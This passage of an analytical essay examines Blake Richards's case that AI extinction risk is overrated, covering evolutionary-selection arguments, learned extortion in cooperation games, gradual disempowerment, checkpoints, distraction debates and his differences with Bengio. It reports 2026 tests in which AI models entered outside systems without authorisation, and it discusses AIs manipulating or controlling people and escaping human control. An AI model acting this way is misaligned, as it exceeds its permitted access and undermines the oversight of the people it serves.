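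This is a good reason to keep automatic systems away from nuclear weapons, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, but it gives little reason to expect a superintelligence to be safe. The machine in the film works as its designers intended, but they gave it a bad rule. A far more capable system could pursue an equally bad objective and would be harder to stop.

In 2026, several AI models entered real outside systems without authorisation while being tested. Anthropic concluded in September that its own models had been reckless in pursuing their assigned tasks, but it found no concealment and no goals beyond those tasks. This finding fits Richards's fear of narrow, careless systems better than the scenario of an AI plotting to survive. But the models were highly capable, so the finding also counts against his hope that capability will bring good judgement.

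### Does selection favour cooperation?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had used evolution to reach the opposite conclusion two months before the statement. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that natural selection applies to anything that varies, passes on its traits and differs in how well it spreads. AI models meet all three conditions, since companies use different ones, base new versions on old ones and drop the ones that perform badly.

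Hendrycks expected this process to favour selfish systems even if nobody wanted them. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and a competitor tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to make more money, and other companies will copy it. He accepted that selection often produces cooperation, but he thought the usual mechanisms would work badly between AIs and people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer. People often cooperate with each other but rarely with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might similarly cooperate among themselves. Group selection wouldn't help either, because a group of only AIs would outcompete a mixed one unless the humans added something.

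For now, customers do most of the selecting among AI models, and they have reasons to reject a model that cheats them, much as dog breeders reject a dog that bites. Hendrycks answers that a model can also spread by merely appearing useful. He and Richards both expect an AI to have reasons to cooperate with people while it needs them, but they disagree about how long it will need them.

Three of the four *Noema* authors, Richards, Lajoie and Agüera y Arcas, later worked on cooperation directly. With Meulemans, Kobayashi and other colleagues, they wrote *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), which examines when self-interested programs learn to cooperate. It uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player does better in any single round by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate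 than if they both defect.

The group compared two kinds of player. A "naive" learner changes its strategy to increase its own reward and takes no account of the fact that its partner is learning too. A "learning-aware" player sees many games in a row and can learn how its moves change its partner's later behaviour. When the two kinds met, the learning-aware player learned to extort the naive one, with strategies similar to ones that Press and Dyson had described in 2012. With the payoffs used in the study, one such strategy looks like this:

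| Last round | Extorter's payoff | Partner's payoff | Chance that extorter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 2 | 30% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 2 | −1 | 50% |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0% |

If the partner always defects, both players soon get nothing. If the partner always cooperates, the extorter cooperates in five rounds out of seven. The partner then averages (5 × 1 + 2 × −1)/7, or about 0.43 per round, and the extorter averages (5 × 1 + 2 × 2)/7, or about 1.29. The partner has no better reply, so a learner that follows only its own reward will gradually come to accept a third of what the extorter gets, instead of the 1 per round it would get under fair cooperation.

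When two learning-aware players with extortion strategies met, each pushed the other to cooperate more until both cooperated fully. This is encouraging for relations between equals. But the result required a mixed population, because learning-aware players that trained only with each other got stuck in mutual defection.

Meulemans and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more complicated game. Two players gather apples, which grow faster when someone stops to clean a polluted river, and each player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware players got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners were exploited but still earned more than they did with players trained by older methods, which is roughly the best case for Richards's mutualism.

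Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, obtained cooperation with a simpler method in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Their agents played half their games against each other and half against a wide variety of fixed strategies, without knowing which kind of opponent they faced. They had to adapt during each game, which made them vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion again led to cooperation. Agents that trained only against another learner, or that knew in advance who they were playing, ended up defecting.

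*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) warns that agents that shape each other's learning cooperate with their equals but "readily manipulate and exploit" those with simpler learning rules or less computing power. It proposes agents that reciprocate instead.

These are small simulated games, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a superintelligence would treat people. People can also recognise extortion, organise and refuse to play, which a naive learner can't do. Still, a person dealing with a superintelligence would be in a position closer to that of the naive learner than that of the equal partner. The research by Richards and his co-authors therefore gives little support to the idea that the stronger party would cooperate on fair terms.

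### Being needed and being well treated

Avoiding extinction would not rule out other bad outcomes. The essay compares AI's need for people to people's need for the plants that produce oxygen. But people still clear forests, breed crops to suit themselves and pull up weeds, because needing enough plants protects very few particular ones. Cattle are in no danger of extinction because people find them useful, but many live badly because of how people use them.

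On the podcast, Richards rejected the idea that an AI would enslave humanity, as well as the idea that it would cause extinction. His argument from dependence is much weaker against enslavement. A superintelligence that relied on miners and electricians would have a reason to keep them alive, but also a reason to control them, since a strike could shut it down. It would also have a reason to replace them, as a country does when it depends on an unreliable foreign supplier. It could cooperate sincerely for years and stop once it had replacements.

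### What happens when dependence ends

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because these institutions depend on them. Labour has received about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies have to pay workers and please customers, and most customers have money because they work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and citizens who obey most laws voluntarily.

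AI could remove these needs without any system going rogue. A firm that keeps people closely involved in every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Investors then put their money into the second firm, and workers see less point in training for jobs that may disappear. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI-run businesses could eventually outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities unaffordable. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction.

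They also explain why people might not stop it. In a simplified model they present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so the warning would come after a period when everything seemed to be going well. Meanwhile, companies that had grown rich from AI would have the money to influence politics and public opinion.

The essay is about a rogue superintelligence that decides to kill people, so this scenario mostly falls outside it. But the scenario undermines the assumption that such a decision is the danger to watch for. Richards thinks a fully automated economy would be undesirable, because people flourish when they do many different things. He expects AI to develop largely as a tool that supplements human abilities. Kulveit's group has the better argument here, because it identifies a pressure to replace people, while Richards mostly hopes that people will choose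 not to.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people can interrupt that progress, the checkpoints in the *Noema* essay might still work.

### The checkpoints in late 2026

The physical checkpoints remain in place because people still run the mines and chip factories, maintain the power grids and build the data centres. No AI system could keep itself going for long without that work. The essay predicted that robotics would lag behind software because programs can be copied almost instantly and machines can't. That has held up so far, and the 2026 NeuroAI paper that Richards co-wrote still described AI as unable to clear a dinner table. But AI is doing more and more engineering work, and if it speeds up the design of robots and factories, hardware development may not stay slow.

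It is less clear that people would use these checkpoints. "Data centers do not build themselves", as the essay says, but the companies that build them are trying to make money and keep up with their rivals. Automation also arrives gradually. A mine might buy driverless trucks one year and automatic drills the next, and each would look like an ordinary improvement. No single purchase marks the point at which the industry stops needing people, so nobody in particular is responsible for stopping there.

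The essay also considers whether a superintelligence could get round the checkpoints by manipulating people into building power plants or deploying weapons. It recommends teaching people about AI and developing software to counter manipulation, just as employers train staff to spot phishing emails. These measures are useful against present-day fraud but are a weak defence against a superintelligence.

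Of the checkpoints, Richards trusts the one on military autonomy least. The essay calls for alarm if governments are building autonomous weapons capable of mass destruction. On the podcast, he said AI should only supplement human decisions in war and never decide to pull the trigger, but he doubted this would hold. His host, Jon Krohn, described the problem in Ukraine, where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. An army that wants its drones to work behind enemy lines therefore has a strong reason to let them choose their own targets. Richards agreed and said this did keep him up at night. Such a drone is a long way from an AI in charge of a nuclear arsenal, but an army that insists on a human operator is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Kulveit's group expects companies to face the same choice.

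## Priorities, regulation and the disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, 2023 to 2026

Richards and his co-authors objected to the words "global priority" in the Center for AI Safety's statement, which put rogue AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war, but they weren't asking anyone to stop studying existential risk. They supported work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that no engineer intended, because both would be useful soon, with or without superintelligence.

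In September 2023 Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar discussed their essay with a writer sympathetic to the AI safety community, who published an account as *Disagreements over the prioritization of existential risk from AI* (2023). Richards said he would have supported the milder statement "Extinction from AI is something that researchers need to consider". He didn't object to conferences or even funding bodies devoted to the subject, but he opposed the idea that every government should spend heavily on it and let it shape regulation.

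The group wanted to deal first with mass surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, biased decision-making, the disruption of work by automation and the concentration of wealth and power. They thought the most serious harm might be people using AI to manipulate other people. Researchers had already documented many of these harms, while a rogue superintelligence was hypothetical.

### Pascal's wager

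The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely God's existence may be, because disbelief risks eternal damnation. Richards and colleagues saw the same reasoning in the case for prioritising extinction. If the importance of a risk is its probability multiplied by the harm it would do, and the harm is infinite, then any probability above zero gives an infinite result. A one-in-a-billion chance then counts for as much as a 50 per cent chance, which leaves nothing to debate.

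This is a sound objection to infinite costs, but the case for worrying about AI doesn't need them. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes had already used a finite example: a 10 per cent chance that out-of-control AI kills 8 billion people within twenty years. That comes to 800 million expected deaths, and the figure falls in step with the probability:

| Chance of 8 billion deaths | Expected deaths |
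|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 8 |

Byrnes chose 10 per cent only as an illustration, and his own best guess was much higher. He imagined Richards replying that the real chance was "1-in-a-gazillion", and called this the crux of their disagreement. He was right, because almost any present harm deserves more attention than a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction, whereas it would take an unusual argument to keep a 1 per cent chance off the list of priorities.

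One such argument is that nobody knows how to reduce the risk. Work on the problem would prevent 80 million expected deaths if it cut the probability from 10 per cent to 9, but none if it left the probability unchanged. Sridhar made a version of this point in the September conversation, when she said experts understood the dangers of autonomous weapons and could act on them, but disagreed about whether even a pause in AI development would make people safer. This is a better reason for caution about spending than the comparison with Pascal, although it is also a reason to fund research into what would work.

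The wager partly applies again if future generations count. If extinction would prevent a trillion people from living, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to an expected loss of a million lives, so a tiny and badly understood probability could again outweigh nearly everything else. Richards has good reason to distrust such calculations, but many people who worry about AI do not think the probability is tiny. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction.

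Richards thinks people make such numbers up. He compared the forecasters to a palaeontologist who wants to know the colour of an extinct dinosaur and has almost no evidence. She could ask her colleagues for probabilities and average them, but that would only make a guess look like knowledge. The comparison works against false precision, but also against his own claim that extinction is "extremely unlikely", because a palaeontologist who has no idea what colour the animal was can't be confident that it wasn't green.

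Richards and colleagues also tried to infer what AI researchers believe from what they do. They asked why researchers who found extinction plausible didn't stop all AI research, or want governments to bomb data centres. But someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent could oppose bombing data centres because it might start a war, and could keep working on AI in the hope of making it safer. Their comparison with asteroids is fairer. Societies spend little on preventing an impact, even though one could end civilisation, because large impacts are rare. But astronomers and geologists can estimate how rare they are, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

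### Finite attention

The argument from attention doesn't depend on infinities. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers and funders can't take on every problem. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so public debate tends to settle on a few subjects. Richards told the writer in September that a politician who hears a long list of AI risks will remember only a few, and that extinction is bound to be one of them. It would displace something like a warning that current models are biased and shouldn't be used for mortgage decisions.

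Richards and colleagues claimed that prioritising extinction risk may get in the way of work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". For example, limits on the open release of models might help to prevent an AI from escaping human control, but they could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, they might spend less time checking whether their results were reproducible or whether their models reinforced social biases.

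These trade-offs are real, but they apply in both directions. If attention is finite, a regulator who spends an hour on mortgage decisions has an hour less for extinction risk. The group could answer that work on present harms also reduces long-term risk, which is roughly how the essay ends, but they also accept that some research on existential risk has immediate benefits, so the benefits run both ways too. The remaining argument for an asymmetry is the suspicion that extinction gets more than its share of attention because it is so dramatic.

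Richards had expressed this suspicion on Twitter before Byrnes wrote his 2022 reply, which quotes the tweets. Richards found it "kinda funny" that people worried about future superintelligence when they already faced "dumb AI with super power over people's lives". He thought superintelligence was unlikely enough this century, and irresponsible use of dumb AI likely enough, that the second worried him much more. He also thought half the appeal of worrying about superintelligence was that it let people, especially in technology, avoid hard questions about the present.

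Byrnes replied that an audience would think a lecturer was nuts for dismissing sea level rise on the grounds that people are dying of heart disease now. One problem is no evidence against the other. He even expected the two AI problems to go together, because large models are hard to inspect, which makes it harder both to fix a social media algorithm and to keep control of a much more capable system. He accepted that donors and researchers have to choose between causes, but wanted them to choose by estimating how much good each option would do. None of this refutes Richards's claim about the memory of politicians, which is about how institutions behave.

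Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence that talk of extinction had distracted institutions. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that Britain's AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk and that some distraction is possible.

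Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training giant AI models, so the group has a stake in the debate. The paper's examples also don't show how much more lawmakers would have done about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. Still, Richards and colleagues predicted that talk of extinction would divert attention from those harms, and they gave no example of this happening.

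Swoboda and colleagues also consider the idea that people can prevent catastrophe by correcting ordinary human failings, such as carelessness and greed, which they should correct anyway. Richards and colleagues similarly suggest that solving present problems may also prevent extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

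### Extinction headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 British and the rest American. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. For all three reading groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

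Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be. The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms were less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
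|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a change at least that large, corrected for the number of tests. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment suggests distraction. Its value in that column is just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fall didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

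This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias and job losses. It is much weaker evidence against the version Richards defends. Participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, as a legislature must when it decides which bills to pass. They also read five headlines once, which is very different from following months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Richards and colleagues thought these resources would run short.

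### Auditors, liability and weapons

Richards said on the Super Data Science Podcast that he wants outside auditors to examine AI models that companies release to the public. He bases this idea on finance, where companies pay independent agencies to assess them because a good rating from a firm such as Moody's reassures investors. An AI auditor might check that a model doesn't leak private data or tell a child to commit suicide.

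Richards would start with voluntary audits, because he fears that compulsory ones could damage a young industry. He cited Europe as an example to avoid. He would add legal liability for obvious negligence. For products that could seriously hurt people, such as self-driving cars, he would either require audits or make companies liable if they had skipped them. Where AI could kill people, he wants the state to "come down with a heavier hand", as it does with medicines, which a company can't get approved just by paying an auditor.

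Richards would also apply strict rules to the military so that humans make any decision to kill. He worries that an autonomous fighter jet, for example, could make a decision that starts a war.

Sorting AI by how dangerous its use is makes sense for AI in cars and weapons. It is harder with a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to write emails and another to give medical advice. An auditor who examines the model before release can't know all its future uses. Regulators would have to either apply the strict rules to the model from the start or check what each customer does with it, and Richards didn't say which he would prefer.

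A more obvious weakness of the voluntary audits is that the company chooses and pays its own auditor. Richards knew that some people would object to this, and Moody's is an unfortunate example. Before the 2008 financial crisis, it and its competitors took fees from banks to rate their mortgage securities, and gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. An auditor who fails a client risks losing it to a more lenient rival. Liability helps only if courts examine the quality of the audit, because a company that can defend itself with any certificate will want the easiest one to get. A government could reduce the problem by collecting the fees and assigning the auditors, but the scheme would then be less voluntary than Richards wanted.

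### Work without workers

Richards has no comparable policy for automation, although he objects to a fully automated economy. He would not want even one part of the economy to run entirely without people. On the podcast he read out a passage by the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein that lists things a human being should be able to do, from changing a diaper to planning an invasion, and ends "Specialization is for insects." He also drew on Karl Marx's idea that workers become alienated when their jobs shrink to one repeated task.

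Richards expected physical work to be safe for decades, with robots helping in factories and on farms while people handled unusual situations. He was more worried about writing, art and office work, where AI improves with scale. He hoped that some planning, and people's natural tendency to trust other people more than machines, would keep humans involved, with AI making artists and lawyers "a hundred times more productive". Keeping every lawyer employed would then require a hundred times as much legal work, so his hope depends on either an enormous increase in demand or rules that he didn't propose.

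### Richards and Bengio

In 2023 *The Economist* published a shorter version of the *Noema* argument, *Fears about AI's Existential Risk Are Overdone*, next to an article in which Bengio set out his concerns. When Krohn asked about the contrast on the podcast, Richards said that their real differences were "relatively small". He agreed that people could use AI for terrible purposes. He also thought it possible, perhaps likely, that misaligned systems would soon do things nobody had anticipated, with very negative consequences. He disagreed with Bengio about whether a rogue superintelligence might wipe out or enslave humanity, which he called "a pretty wild hypothetical" that deserved only a small share of research.

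Hinton was the more pessimistic of Richards's two famous colleagues. He told a conference in May 2023 that AI systems would learn from novels and Machiavelli how to manipulate people, according to Fortune (2023). Even if they couldn't pull levers themselves, he said, "they can certainly get us to pull levers". He wasn't sure there was a solution. Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns but that just saying "We're doomed" would not help.

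Bengio's career fits poorly with the distraction argument. The *Noema* essay praises the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI as a response to present harms. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls that the declaration grew out of discussions he started with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities. He then read a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns about losing control of superhuman AI, and became more aware of the possible danger. He went on to lead an international working group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022. His career shows that the two concerns can coexist, although one person's career can't settle how governments behave.

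In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio proposes a single regulatory framework, centred on human rights, for all the harms AI might cause. He told the journalist Garrison Lovely that the choice between AI ethics and AI safety was a false one. Richards and colleagues also regretted the split between the two fields. They noted that leading ethics researchers had not signed the extinction statement and criticised some people in AI ethics for dismissing progress in AI altogether.

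Bengio has since had a chance to put the combined approach into practice as chair of an international scientific report on AI safety, a role he took on in November 2023. The report brought together 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Its May 2024 interim version covered bias and disinformation as well as national security and loss of control, according to TIME. Full editions followed in 2025 and 2026. A report like this could still leave policymakers thinking mainly about extinction if, as Richards fears, they remember only the most frightening item on a list, but it doesn't require them to choose between the two kinds of risk.

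Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. Bengio includes outcomes in which AI severely damages human rights and democracy, even if most people survive. Richards already regards many such dangers as urgent. Sridhar complained in the September conversation that people would start by defending the rogue AI scenario and, when challenged, switch to one in which a human organisation misuses a powerful AI. Lajoie similarly complained that people treated his doubts about extinction as a denial of every other serious harm. Separating misuse from rogue AI would remove these misunderstandings and leave Richards and Bengio with a narrower dispute about loss of control.

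Richards expects a superintelligence that wants to survive to conclude that it should cooperate with people. Bengio, by contrast, founded the non-profit research organisation LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts without having goals of its own. This precaution is mostly unnecessary if Richards is right about cooperation, but if he is wrong, an AI with no wish to survive is much safer than one that people can only hope will cooperate.

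The two could still agree on a good deal of policy. In the September conversation, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar suggested that the ethics and extinction camps jointly ask politicians for audits, interpretable AI systems, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Richards compared AI risk to climate science in the 1970s, when the data was not yet clear, and said he would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble that of about 2000. He granted that earlier limits on emissions would have made today's transition easier, but thought that restricting industry too soon would have deprived people of many of the benefits of industrialisation.

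His statements in this comparison all date from 2023, before most of the AI systems that might count as evidence existed. His test also assumes that the evidence will become clear while there is still time to act on it, but with AI there may not be decades to do so, as there were with climate change.
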